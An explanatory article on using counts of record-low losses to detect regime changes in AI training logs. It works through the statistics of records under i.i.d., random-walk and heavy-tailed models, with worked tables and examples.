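# Record counts as a test for regime changes in AI training logs

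## Records, running bests and what a training log contains

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in thousands or millions of small steps to reduce its errors. The software keeps a log, which nearly always includes the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are. A record is a loss lower than every earlier loss in the same series. If the process that generates a series stays the same throughout, probability theory gives exact laws for how many records the series should contain and when they should occur. An engineer can compare the records in a log with those laws and treat a clear departure as evidence that something changed.

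The comparison is useful when new best losses come close together. Suppose a run has gone a long time without one and then reaches three within an hour. The network may still be learning at the same pace as before. The process may have changed, because someone altered a setting or the network began to learn something new. Or the three lows may be luck, since losses fluctuate and occasionally reach a new low by chance.

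### Ten losses, marked by hand

| Position | Loss | Record indicator | Running best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.31 | 1 | 2.31 |
| 2 | 2.35 | 0 | 2.31 |
| 3 | 2.28 | 1 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 2.33 | 0 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 2.30 | 0 | 2.28 |
| 6 | 2.29 | 0 | 2.28 |
| 7 | 2.21 | 1 | 2.21 |
| 8 | 2.19 | 1 | 2.19 |
| 9 | 2.24 | 0 | 2.19 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0 | 2.19 |

This invented series has four records, at positions 1, 3, 7 and 8. The first value counts as a record because nothing precedes it. Wergen (2012) follows this convention in *Records in stochastic processes*, a review of the field. A tie does not count, since a record must beat every earlier value. The record indicator is 1 at a record and 0 elsewhere, so the column sums to the number of records. The running best is the lowest loss so far, and it changes only when a record occurs.

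The record age is the number of positions a record stands before a later value breaks it. The opening loss has a record age of 2, and the next two records have ages of 4 and 1. The record at position 8 still stands when the series ends, so its final age is unknown. The record rate is the probability that the value at a given position is a record.

Records depend only on the order of the values. All ten losses would be records if they were sorted from highest to lowest, but only the first would be if they were sorted from lowest to highest. A logarithmic scale preserves the order, so it doesn't change which losses are records.

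Machine-learning practice relies on the running best far more than on the number of records. *FML-bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out machine-learning research, averages the running best over all steps, so an agent that improves early and holds its lead gets a higher score. It also notes the step at which the best result first appeared, which is the position of the last record, but it does not count records. A debugging method in *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) does not count them either. It stores the lowest loss so far and divides the current loss by it. A steep rise in this ratio warns that the run is diverging, meaning that the loss is growing when it should fall.

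### Chance and change

Deciding whether four records in ten are too many requires a null model, which describes precisely how the series would behave if nothing of interest were happening. The standard one treats the values as independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each value comes separately from the same distribution, as with repeated rolls of one die. The i.i.d. null also assumes that there are no ties, and under it the record rate at position n is 1/n, whatever the distribution.

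That law also holds under a weaker condition called exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the values is equally likely. If we write the ten losses on cards, shuffle them and turn them over one at a time, the draws are not independent, because 2.19 cannot come up twice. But every order is still equally likely, and records depend only on the order.

A regime change is a point after which the process that generates the values behaves differently. An excess of records does not by itself prove that one occurred. *RecordTest* (Castillo-Mateo, Cebrián and Asín, 2023) explains that if the values are independent, a departure from the expected pattern of records is evidence that their distribution changed over time. That change can be a steady drift with no turning point, or a growth in spread. A loss whose average stays constant while its fluctuations widen will also set extra records.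 If the values are not independent, the departure may come from correlation between neighbouring values.

A loss is supposed to drift steadily downward, so almost any healthy run departs from the i.i.d. null, and the engineer learns only that training worked. A trend-adjusted null is more useful because it allows for a known smooth improvement, so only departures from that improvement count as evidence. One way to build it is to fit a smooth curve to the losses and look for records among the residuals, the differences between the observed losses and the curve.

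Some machine-learning papers use the word "regime" for events inside the network. *Regime Change Hypothesis* (2026) concerns the pattern of active and inactive units, and reports that this pattern usually settles earlier in training than the weights do. *Leap+Verify* (2026) sorts moments of training into chaotic, transition and stable regimes by how similar the network's internal activity is from one saved copy to the next. Such changes may or may not affect the loss, and a record test can detect them only if they affect the logged values.

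### What the numbers measure

The loss at a single training step is noisy because each step uses only a small sample of the training data, called a mini-batch. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the usual size as between 10 and 1,000 examples. Some mini-batches are easier than others, so the loss moves up and down even when the network has barely changed. This mini-batch noise can produce a record by itself.

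Validation loss is the loss on data that the network does not train on. Engineers compute it at intervals, normally on the same examples each time, so that changes in the loss don't come from changes in the examples. Validation loss can stop improving while the training loss continues to fall. *Bayesian Active Learning of Ion Loss-Cone Boundaries in Tokamaks* (2026), a fusion-physics paper, describes a network whose validation loss followed the training loss for most of the run and then flattened while the training loss kept falling. The researchers kept the version of the network that set the last record for lowest validation loss and ignored the new lows that the training loss reached afterwards.

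A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network's state. Google advises engineers to keep the best few checkpoints, because the best one is often not the last, particularly when validation results fluctuate around a level. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss can mislead, because a record low loss doesn't show that the network improved in other respects, which need separate measurement. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) studied training runs in which the network's internal representations became less readable while the loss kept improving. In every such run, the checkpoint with the lowest loss came at or after the start of the decline.

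Two settings affect how a log looks. The learning rate controls how far the weights move at each step. Engineers usually vary it on a schedule, and a planned reduction can produce a series of new lows, as expected. The random seed fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Repeating a run with a new seed gives a somewhat different result. In *Leap+Verify*, a small GPT-2 language model finished with a validation loss of 1.616, give or take 0.007, across five seeds. A larger model, Qwen 2.5-1.5B, ranged from 0.797 to 0.843. An improvement of 0.005 on the previous best is well within the variation between seeds.

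Logs differ greatly in how much of this they keep for later study. *The BUTTER Zone* (Tripp, Perr-Sauer and colleagues, 2022) is among the more detailed, with 20 performance measures for every epoch, or pass through the training data, of 11 million runs. It repeats each experiment about 24 times on average, with a different seed each time, so a reader can see how much the seed affects the results.

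### Three kinds of series

Records can come from evaluations within one training run, from the scores of successive experiments, or from public bests across models or submissions. The same calculation means something different in each case. Here, an attempt is one scored try, such as a training run, a submission or a model release, whether or not it set a record.

| Series | One position is | Failures visible? | A regime change would mean |
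|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations within one run | one measurement of the loss | yes, worse values stay in the log | the network started to learn differently, or someone changed the training |
| Successive experiments | the final score of one run | yes, if the log keeps discarded runs | the search started to produce better or worse candidates |
| Public bests | one submission or model release | mostly not | new attempts started to have a different chance of beating the best |

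Bookkeeping is simple within one run. The *Leap+Verify* runs lasted 2,000 steps with a checkpoint every 50, giving 40 positions per seed. The log includes every evaluation, good or bad, although it may omit restarts and abandoned runs. But the losses are not independent. The network changes only slightly between checkpoints, so neighbouring losses tend to be close.

*autoresearch* (karpathy, 2026) is a convenient example of successive experiments. The program lets an AI agent improve a small language model overnight. The agent edits the training code, trains for five minutes, checks the validation loss (in bits per byte of text) and keeps or discards the edit. It runs about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 in a night, and each run is one position in the sequence. A record test needs the total number of attempts, so the log has to include the discarded edits as well as the kept ones.

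The programs an agent keeps may not match the records, either. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a system in which teams of agents share one current best program. A candidate replaces that program immediately only if it wins by more than twice the noise level, the spread of scores when the same code runs repeatedly. If the gain is smaller, the candidate is run again with a new seed, and both runs must beat the current best. A candidate can therefore set a record in the raw scores and still be rejected. A later candidate can then score slightly below the rejected one, pass its second run and become the new best without setting a record. Anyone counting records has to decide whether to count records in the raw scores or replacements of the current best.

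Public lists of best results are the hardest case because they leave out most of the series. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI agents worked for two weeks on a public contest to reach a target validation loss in as few training steps as possible. They made about 10,000 runs and brought the best result down from 2,990 steps to 2,930. A list of best results would contain only a tiny fraction of those runs.

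Some leaderboards omit failed attempts by design. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the Ladder algorithm, which releases a new score only if it beats the previous best by some margin and otherwise repeats the old one. This limits how much entrants can learn about the test data from repeated attempts. Every entry in a list built that way is a record, and the list doesn't show how many attempts were made. Adding dates doesn't solve this, because if twice as many people enter this year, records will come faster even if attempts are generally no better than before.

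### Where record tests come from

Statisticians developed these tests for data other than AI training logs. Castillo-Mateo and colleagues trace the idea of combining several types of record in one test to a 1954 paper by Foster and Stuart. Castillo-Mateo and colleagues wrote their software for questions such as whether a warming climate has changed the number of record temperatures, and *An Introduction to the RecordTest Package* uses daily temperatures from Zaragoza and Olympic records in the 200 metres as sample data. Wergen's review also covers stock prices, superconductors and evolutionary biology.

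As of December 2026, no published study appears to apply a record test to a training-loss curve. Researchers who look for changes in training use other statistics. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) uses ordinary change-point detection, which splits a series where its average or distribution shifts, to find the checkpoint at which a language model starts to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) is closer to a record test because it works from single logged quantities such as the loss, but it uses them to estimate how complex the network's dynamics are.

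*Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* tested three standard change detectors on every available signal. Even the best combinations of detector and signal, chosen with hindsight, raised an alarm within ten epochs of the onset in only 9 of 26 declines, and they gave false alarms in some runs without a decline. These results leave room for another method, but they are not evidence that counting records would do better.

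Two published works on progress over many attempts come close to this subject. *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) mainly models the size of each improvement in video-game speedruns and machine-learning benchmarks, and does not test the number of records against chance. *Beyond Foundation Models* (Chistyakov, Sergazinov and Babenko, 2026) uses the record law to explain why results keep improving with a larger search for hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, that engineers choose before training.

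The search picks a subset of K configurations from a pool of C. Suppose someone measured the exact quality of all M possible subsets in random order. If no two are equally good, the i-th subset is a record with probability 1/i, so the expected number of records is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M, or roughly the natural logarithm of M. The qualities are exchangeable but not independent, like cards dealt from a shuffled pack. For a pool of 4,000 and subsets of 200, M is about 10 to the power 343, yet the formula gives only about 790 records. Doubling the pool adds about K times the logarithm of 2, or about 140 records.

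In experiments by Chistyakov and colleagues, the rate at which the chosen subsets beat random ones rose roughly with the logarithm of the pool size, and the fitted curves accounted for between 90% and 98% of the variation. The record argument assumes a search that goes through subsets in random order with perfect knowledge, but the real search adds configurations one at a time and judges them on a limited number of artificial tasks. The researchers therefore treat the fit as empirical and use the record argument to motivate the shape of the curve, not to prove it.

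## How many records chance alone produces

A log of 1,000 losses in which nothing changes from start to finish contains seven or eight records on average. An argument about ordering gives this average, the probability of every possible count, and the likely timing of the records. *On the Mathematical Theory of Records* (Stepanov, 2021) dates the subject from a 1952 paper by K. N. Chandler. *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards* (Glick, 1978), a survey, proves most of the main results with elementary probability.

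### Why the record rate is 1/n

The first loss is a record by convention. The second is as likely to fall below the first as above it, so it is a record with probability 1/2. The third is equally likely to be the lowest, middle or highest of the three, so it is a record with probability 1/3. In general, the loss at position n is equally likely to take any of the n ranks among the first n losses. Only the lowest rank makes it a record, so the record rate is 1/n, or 1% at position 100.

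This argument does not use the shape of the distribution. The lecture notes *Extremes and Records* (Sabhapandit, 2019) give a calculation for record highs that shows why the shape has no effect. For record lows in loss, let x be the loss at position n, and let u be the probability that a single draw from the same distribution is higher than x. The n − 1 earlier losses are all higher than x with probability u to the power n − 1. If there are no ties, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution. The record rate is therefore the average of u to the power n − 1 over that interval, which is 1/n.

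Heavy tails make no difference, even though they fairly often produce extremely low losses that might be expected to block later records for a long time. Replacing each loss by its u exactly reverses the order, so each record low becomes a record high at the same position. The values of u follow the same uniform distribution whatever the distribution of the losses, so the counts and timings of records must also have the same distribution.

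The sizes of the improvements do depend on the distribution. If the losses are uniformly distributed between a floor and a ceiling, each record closes half the remaining gap to the floor on average, so the improvements shrink. If the lower tail is exponential, each record beats the previous one by the same average amount.

One of the law's two conditions is that no values are tied. Stepanov notes that when values are discrete, such as whole numbers, the timing of records depends on the distribution. Heavily rounded losses in a training log have this problem.

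The other condition is exchangeability. Glick's results do not require independence, as the earlier example of shuffled cards showed. If a random seed lowers every loss in a series by the same unknown amount, the losses are dependent but their order does not change, so the record rate is still 1/n. Exchangeability fails when neighbouring values resemble each other more than distant ones do, as in a random walk, where each value is the previous one plus a random step.

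### Why one record says nothing about the next

Records at different positions are also independent. If we sort the first n − 1 losses from lowest to highest, the next loss can land in any of n gaps: below them all, between two neighbours, or above them all. Each gap has probability 1/n, regardless of the order in which the earlier losses arrived, and only the bottom gap produces a record. The probability that the next loss sets a record is therefore 1/n, whichever earlier losses were records.

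Stepanov credits the result to Alfréd Rényi, whose paper on the subject is *Théorie des éléments saillants d'une suite d'observations* (1962). Because a record at one position doesn't change the chance of a record at another, their probabilities multiply. The ten losses in the earlier example had records at positions 7 and 8, and the chance of that is 1/7 times 1/8, or 1 in 56.

This independence holds for someone who knows when the earlier records occurred but not how low they were. Each new record means that a later loss must be lower still to set another. If an engineer sees that the current best is far below every other loss in the log, the next loss has less than a 1/n chance of beating it.

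The chance of the exact pattern in the example, with records at positions 1, 3, 7 and 8 only, is the product of the probabilities for all ten positions. Most of the factors cancel, which leaves Glick's formula. The chance is 1 divided by the product of the series length and, for each record after the first, its position minus 1. Here that product is 10 × 2 × 6 × 7 = 840, so the chance is 1 in 840.

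Godrèche, Majumdar and Schehr (2017), in *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series*, write the same law in terms of record ages. They count the last record's age up to and including the end of the series, so the ages add up to N. The ages in the example are then 2, 4, 1 and 3. Their running totals are 2, 6, 7 and 10, and the product of these totals is again 840.

The record indicators are independent. Sabhapandit goes too far in concluding from this product form that the times at which records fall are independent of one another. The times must increase, so after a record at position 50, a later record cannot fall at position 20.

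### The average and the spread

The number of records is the sum of the record indicators, so its mean is the sum of the record rates:

H_N = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

This is the N-th harmonic number, H_N. For large N it is close to ln N + 0.577, where ln is the natural logarithm. The k-th indicator has a variance of 1/k − 1/k². Because the indicators are independent, their variances add, so the variance of the count is H_N minus the sum of 1/k² from k = 1 to N. That sum approaches 1.645, so the variance is about ln N − 1.07 in a long series.

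| Values in the series (N) | Mean number of records | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.93 | 1.17 |
| 40 | 4.28 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 5.19 | 1.88 |
| 1,000 | 7.49 | 2.42 |
| 10,000 | 9.79 | 2.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.39 | 3.57 |

Making a series ten times longer adds only about 2.3 records on average. Glick found that acquaintances usually guessed too many records for 65 values, and that even mathematicians and statisticians greatly overestimated the number for 1,000 or a million values. The count also varies a lot relative to its mean. With 100 values, counts from three to seven are within about one standard deviation of the mean.

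Glick became interested in the subject through a practical use of this slow growth. Suppose a laboratory wants the breaking strength of the weakest of 1,000 wooden beams. It can load the first beam until it breaks, then load each later beam only up to the lowest breaking load so far. A beam breaks only if it sets a new record low. The laboratory finds the weakest beam and, if the beams come in random order, breaks between seven and eight on average.

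Glick also compared the formula with 65 years of monthly rainfall in Vancouver. Glick counted record highs and record lows for each calendar month, reading each series forwards and then backwards, which gave 48 counts. They averaged 4.77 records, and the formula gives 4.76. The match is closer than anyone should expect, because the 48 counts use each rainfall figure four times and so are not independent. The same exercise with hours of sunshine gave about 4.67. Glick points out that athletics results do not fit the formula because performances have improved over several decades.

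### The exact distribution, worked for five losses

Five losses without ties can arrive in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. We can count the orders with a given number of records by adding one loss at a time. The fifth loss can take any of five ranks among the five losses. It adds a record if it is the lowest, and leaves the count unchanged in the other four ranks. So the number of five-loss orders with two records is four times the number of four-loss orders with two records, plus the number of four-loss orders with one, which is 4 × 11 + 6 = 50. The same rule gives the rest of the table.

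| Losses | 1 record | 2 records | 3 records | 4 records | 5 records | Total orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | | | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | | | | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | | | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 1 | | 24 |
| 5 | 24 | 50 | 35 | 10 | 1 | 120 |

Dividing the last row by 120 gives probabilities of 20%, 41.7%, 29.2%, 8.3% and 0.8% for one to five records. A series has one record only if its lowest loss comes first, which leaves 24 possible orders for the other four. It has five records only if the losses arrive in strictly falling order, which happens in one way. The average number of records is (24 × 1 + 50 × 2 + 35 × 3 + 10 × 4 + 1 × 5) / 120 = 274/120 = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 2.28.

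The entries are the unsigned Stirling numbers of the first kind. For a series of N values, the probability of M records is the Stirling number for N and M divided by N!, the number of possible orders. That Stirling number is also the coefficient of xᴹ in the expansion of x(x + 1)(x + 2)…(x + N − 1). For N = 5, the expansion is 24x + 50x² + 35x³ + 10x⁴ + x⁵.

Stirling numbers also count permutations by their cycles. If five people put their names in a hat and each draws one, going from each person to the one whose name they drew eventually leads back to the start, which completes a cycle. The number of cycles has the same distribution as the number of records in five losses, so results about cycles in random permutations also apply to records.

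Calculated from the Stirling numbers, the probability that chance alone produces at least four records in a series of ten losses, as many as in the earlier example, is 29%.

### The Poisson approximation

Stirling numbers become enormous as N grows. A computer can avoid them by calculating the probabilities one position at a time, but the Poisson distribution is simpler for rough work. It describes how many events occur when there are many independent opportunities, each with a small chance of producing one. Records nearly fit that description if we exclude the first, which is certain.

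Godrèche and Luck (2008), in *A record-driven growth process*, show that in a long series the number of records after the first approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean ln N. They add that this is right only to leading order, because the true mean is lower by a constant. Using the exact mean, H_N − 1, improves the fit but does not make it perfect, because a Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean, while the variance of the number of records after the first is about 0.64 less than its mean. Most of that gap comes from the first few positions, where records are common, with a chance of 1/2 at position 2 and 1/3 at position 3.

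| Method, for a series of 100 values | Chance of 10 or more records |
|---|---|
| Exact distribution | 1.8% |
| Poisson with mean H_N − 1 = 4.19 | 2.7% |
| Poisson with mean ln N = 4.61 | 4.5% |

Both approximations overstate the probability of a large number of records, so an engineer who relies on them will sometimes miss a real excess but won't raise extra false alarms. The distribution of the count also approaches a normal distribution as N grows, but Glick warns that the normal approximation is very poor even at N = 1,000, so the exact probabilities are better for most logs.

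The Poisson formula works much better on a late stretch of a series, where each record is unlikely. Between positions n and bn, where n is large, the number of records is approximately Poisson with mean ln b. Glick attributes this general law to Meyer Dwass. In the second half of a long series, for example, the mean is ln 2, or 0.69. That half contains no records 50% of the time, one 35% of the time and two or more 15% of the time.

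### When the records occur

The last record in a series is its lowest value, and under the i.i.d. null the lowest value is equally likely to be at any position. For an even number of values, the chance that the second half contains no record is therefore one half, whether the series has 10 values or 10,000. The last tenth of a series contains no record 90% of the time. If a log looks like a draw from one fixed distribution, a long final stretch without a new best is no sign that anything has gone wrong.

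The same reasoning gives the wait for the next record. A record set at position j still stands at position n with probability j/n. For example, a record set at position 100 has a 50% chance of still standing at position 200 and a 10% chance at position 1,000.

Godrèche and Luck derive from this an exact method for generating record times without simulating any losses. The method divides the current record's position by a random number U between 0 and 1, drops the fraction and adds 1 to get the next record's position. If the current record is at position 8 and U = 0.3, then 8/0.3 is about 26.7, so the next record is at position 27.

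At late positions the rounding hardly matters, and the ratio of one record's position to the next is uniform on (0, 1). Glick credits Tata with this limit and Shorrock with proving that successive ratios become independent. Since the recipe divides by a random number each time, the natural logarithm of the position grows by a random amount that averages 1 from each record to the next. Records are therefore evenly scattered in logarithmic time. The expected number is 2.26 between positions 10 and 100, 2.30 between 100 and 1,000, and 2.30 between 1,000 and 10,000. Bunching on this scale is a departure from the even scatter, which makes it a natural basis for a test.

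Records produced by chance are unevenly spaced. After a record at position 1,000, the chance of another within the next 100 positions is 9%. A result that Godrèche and colleagues give for the shortest record age implies that about 63% of long series contain at least one record that the next value breaks. Most of these pairs come early, when records are frequent.

Rényi proved that the even scatter implies two limits: the number of records divided by ln N approaches 1 as N grows, and the r-th root of the r-th record's position approaches e, about 2.718, as r grows. Each record therefore tends to come at nearly three times the position of the previous one, although any single ratio can be far from that.

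### How long records stand

The expected wait for the next record is infinite. For example, a record at position 8 remains unbroken for at least k more values with probability 8/(8 + k). The expected wait is the sum of these probabilities: 8/8 + 8/9 + 8/10 and so on. The terms shrink so slowly that the sum grows without limit. Chandler proved this in the 1952 paper.

The average wait for the next record is infinite because a small share of waits are extraordinarily long. The median waits are finite, and the most probable wait is a single position. Glick reports a median wait of 4 positions after the second record, 10 after the third and 26 after the fourth, rising to 1,316 after the eighth. The median grows by a factor of 2.5 to 2.7 with each record, close to e.

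In a real log, the end of the series cuts these waits short, so the average is finite but depends on the length of the log. The opening value remains the record for an average of 7.5 positions in a series of 1,000 and 9.8 in a series of 10,000. Average record ages will therefore differ between two logs of different lengths even when both follow the i.i.d. null.

One record usually stands for much of the series. Godrèche and colleagues give the average age of the longest-lasting record as about 0.624 N, where N is the length of the series and the last record is counted as standing until the end. That is some 624 positions in a series of 1,000, while the average age of all the records in such a series is only around 150.

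The constant, 0.62433 to five places, is called the Golomb–Dickman constant. It is also the average share of a random permutation taken up by its longest cycle. Godrèche and Luck reached it while studying a model network in which each new node links to the best existing node. They track R, the longest record age so far as a share of the series up to the latest record. When the next record arrives, the series has grown, so the old longest age shrinks to a share U × R, where U is the earlier record's position divided by the later one's. The age that has just ended takes up a share 1 − U. The new R is the larger of these two shares. Repeating this step many times with fresh random values of U leads to a stable distribution in which R averages 0.624.

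The same constant, about five in eight, is the probability that a record late in a series stands longer than every record before it. A new longest drought is therefore normal in a log that follows the i.i.d. null, and an engineer who treats each one as a sign of trouble will usually be wrong.

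## What heavy tails and the Lévy index change

A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are far more common than under the normal distribution. The Lévy index μ describes how heavy the tails are. For μ below 2, the chance of a value more than a distance x from the centre falls roughly in proportion to 1/x^μ when x is large. Doubling the distance halves that chance if μ = 1 and cuts it to about 35% of its previous value if μ = 1.5, so a smaller μ means heavier tails. The value μ = 2 covers every distribution with a finite variance, including the normal distribution.

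In an i.i.d. series, the index affects the size of the improvements but not the number or timing of records. Suppose the chance of a value more than x below the centre is exactly 1/x^μ for every x above 1. The logarithm of the distance from the centre then has an exponential tail, so each new record adds the same amount to it on average. Each new record therefore multiplies the previous record's distance by a random factor, whose median is 2 to the power 1/μ. This is 1.6 for μ = 1.5, 2 for μ = 1 and 4 for μ = 0.5.

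Most training losses cannot fall below zero, so their record lows cannot keep falling without limit. Heavy tails in a raw loss appear as upward spikes, which never set a record low. A quantity with no lower bound, such as the logarithm of the loss, can have a heavy lower tail.

### Records in a random walk

The index can matter more in a random walk, where each value is the previous one plus a random jump. *Universal Record Statistics of Random Walks and Lévy Flights* (Majumdar and Ziff, 2008) derives the record laws for walks whose jumps are i.i.d., continuous and symmetric, meaning that a jump up is as likely as a jump down of the same size. When μ is below 2, such a walk is a Lévy flight, with many small jumps and an occasional very large one. The paper counts record highs, but by symmetry its results also hold for record lows.

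The argument starts from Erik Sparre Andersen's theorem that a walk stays above its starting value for k jumps with probability C(2k, k)/4^k, where C(2k, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 2k. The probability is 1/2 for one jump, 3/8 for two and 5/16 for three, whatever the distribution of the jumps.

A walk of two jumps shows why the probability of staying above the start doesn't depend on the distribution of jump sizes. The walk stays above its start if both jumps go up, which has probability 1/4. It also stays above if the first jump goes up and the second is a smaller jump down. An up followed by a down has probability 1/4, and either jump is equally likely to be the larger, so this case adds 1/8. The total is 3/8, however heavy the tails are.

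This result gives the distribution of record ages. A record low stands until the walk first drops below it. The probability that this happens at the k-th jump is the probability of staying above the record for k − 1 jumps minus the probability of staying above it for k. For the first three jumps, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/8 and 1/16. What happens after a record depends only on later jumps, so each completed record age is an independent draw from this distribution. The last record still stands when the walk ends, so its factor is the probability of staying above it for all the remaining jumps.

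For example, a walk of three jumps has exactly two records if the opening value's record age is 1, 2 or 3. The probabilities are 1/2 × 3/8, 1/8 × 1/2 and 1/16, which add up to 5/16. Summing over all possible ages in the same way gives the exact law. With the starting value counted as a record, the probability of M records in N jumps is

C(2N − M + 1, N) / 2^(2N − M + 1)

| Records among four values | Random walk (three jumps) | i.i.d. values |
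|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 31.3% | 45.8% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 4.2% |

For every Lévy index, the number of records in a walk of N steps has a mean of about 2√(N/π) and a standard deviation of about √((2 − 4/π)N) when N is large.

| Length (N) | Random walk, mean ± standard deviation | i.i.d. values, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.3 ± 7.9 | 5.2 ± 1.9 |
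| 1,000 | 36 ± 26 | 7.5 ± 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 113 ± 85 | 9.8 ± 2.9 |

A count of 113 records in 10,000 values would be overwhelming evidence against the i.i.d. null, even though the walk followed the same rules from start to finish. A low count is less informative, because about 6% of walks with 10,000 jumps have ten records or fewer. The distribution of counts for a walk looks like the right half of a bell curve, and the two most likely counts are always one and two.

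Records in a walk also come in clusters. After a record, the next value is another record with probability 1/2, because it only takes one more jump in the same direction, even though the overall record rate around position 10,000 is 0.6%. A burst of records in such a series may therefore be ordinary behaviour.

The longest record age barely distinguishes the two models, averaging 0.627 N in a walk and 0.624 N in an i.i.d. series. If every jump is exactly one unit up or down, the walk often ties its record without breaking it, and Majumdar and Ziff found that the mean number of records falls by a factor of √2, from 113 to about 80 for 10,000 jumps. Coarse rounding in a log could have a similar effect.

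### Adding a steady drift

Once a random walk has a drift, the Lévy index changes the number of records. In *Record statistics and persistence for a random walk with a drift*, Majumdar, Schehr and Wergen (2012) added a constant c to every jump. They counted record highs, but improvements in a loss are record lows, so an upward drift in their walk corresponds to a downward drift in the loss.

After n jumps, the drift has moved the walk by c × n, while the random jumps have typically moved it by an amount that grows as n^(1/μ). The random part therefore grows faster and eventually exceeds the drift if μ is below 1, and the reverse happens if μ is above 1. The balance between the two produces five regimes.

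| Lévy index of the jumps | Drift | Mean number of records | Mean age of the longest-lasting record |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | any | grows as √n | about 0.627 n |
| exactly 1 | any | grows as a power of n that depends on the drift | a share of n that depends on the drift |
| between 1 and 2 | towards new records | grows in proportion to n | grows as n^(1/μ) |
| 2 | towards new records | grows in proportion to n | grows as the logarithm of n |
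| above 1, up to 2 | away from new records | levels off | nearly n |

When μ is below 1, even a strong drift changes only the constant in front of √n in the record count, because nearly all of the walk's displacement comes from enormous jumps.

At μ = 1, the power itself depends on the drift. Majumdar and colleagues give a formula from Le Doussal and Wiese for Cauchy jumps, half of which are smaller than one unit. In it, the power is 1/2 + arctan(c)/π, where c is the drift per jump, positive when the drift helps set records. After 10,000 jumps, the formula gives about 1,090 records with a helpful drift of one unit per jump, 113 with no drift and 11 with an equal adverse drift. The last figure is close to the 9.8 expected from i.i.d. values, so two very different processes can produce nearly the same count.

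With a helpful drift and μ above 1, a constant fraction of all values are records in the long run. The index still affects the fluctuations in the record count, which grow as √n if the jumps have a finite variance and as n^(1/μ) if they do not. It has an even larger effect on droughts, the waits between records. In a log ten times as long, the longest drought is about 4.6 times as long if μ = 1.5, but only a fixed amount longer if μ = 2. A long drought is therefore much stronger evidence of a change when the jumps have light tails.

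With an adverse drift and μ above 1, each new record has the same chance of never being beaten. The total number of records then follows a geometric distribution, like the number of coin tosses needed to get the first head, and the count eventually stops growing no matter how long the walk continues.

### How large the improvements are, and what noise adds

Even without drift, the Lévy index affects the size of the improvements in a walk. This matters to anyone who ignores small improvements, as some automated research systems do by requiring a candidate to win by a margin. In *Record-Breaking Statistics for Random Walks in the Presence of Measurement Error*, Edery, Kostinski and colleagues (2013) counted only values that beat the previous best by at least a margin δ. The number of these records still grows as √n for every jump distribution, but a larger margin leaves fewer of them.

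If the jump sizes follow an exponential distribution, a margin equal to the average jump size keeps 37% of the records, and a margin twice as large keeps 14%. With normally distributed jumps, the share falls even faster at large margins. With Lévy jumps, it falls only as 1/δ^(μ/2), so for μ = 1, quadrupling a large margin δ halves the number of records. The improvements have heavier tails than the jumps themselves because many jumps can occur between one record and the next, and any of them may be huge.

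Edery and colleagues also simulated noisy readings, using 5,000 walks of a million jumps each. The record count again grew as √n, but noise raised it because some readings looked like records when the true position was not one. They compared each noisy reading with the true earlier positions. In a training log the earlier readings are noisy too, and one that noise has pushed down can block later records, so the increase may not occur there.

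### Using records to detect heavy tails

Records can also reveal heavy tails if the data have a trend. Wergen, Franke and Krug (2011), in *Correlations between record events in sequences of random variables*, studied independent values with a linear trend towards new records. They divided the probability that two neighbouring values are both records by the product of their separate record rates. This ratio is 1 if the two events are independent, above 1 if a record at one value makes a record at the other more likely, and below 1 if it makes one less likely.

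The ratio is always 1 without a trend, but with a trend it depends on the tail of the distribution. One record makes another less likely if the random part is bounded or normally distributed, and generally makes another more likely if the random part has power-law tails. If the random part follows a Gumbel distribution, records remain independent however strong the trend is. Any correlation is strongest between records at adjacent steps and weakens as they get further apart.

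A record at one position has two opposite effects on the chance of a record at the next. It raises the value that the next entry must exceed, which makes another record less likely, but it also shows that no earlier outlier was higher, which makes another record more likely. The two effects cancel exactly in an i.i.d. series. With heavy tails and a trend, an outlier can prevent new records for a long time, so ruling one out is informative and the second effect is larger.

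Franke, Wergen and Krug (2011), in *Correlations of record events as a test for heavy-tailed distributions*, turned this into a test for small data sets. Their main example uses 64 values:

1. Pick 16 of the values at random and put them in a sequence.
2. Add a linear trend, so that the k-th value in the sequence increases by c × k.
3. Note whether the 15th value is a record, whether the 16th is, and whether both are.
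4. Repeat with thousands or millions of random subsets and calculate the ratio.
5. Repeat for a range of trends and for subsets of other sizes.

A ratio above 1 that grows with the size of the subset indicates heavy tails. The method works with only 64 values because they contain about 490 trillion subsets of 16. These subsets overlap, so using more of them reduces the error only up to a point.

In the example, the ratio was above 1 for 64 draws from a Lévy distribution with μ = 1.3 and below 1 for 64 normal draws. The researchers then tested citation counts for papers published in 1981, which other work had shown to be heavy-tailed. Three random samples of 64 papers all gave ratios above 1. In one sample, removing the two most-cited papers did not change the result. In another, the top paper had more than ten times as many citations as the next. Without it, the ratio stayed above 1 but no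 longer grew with the size of the subset, so only one of the two signs of a heavy tail remained.

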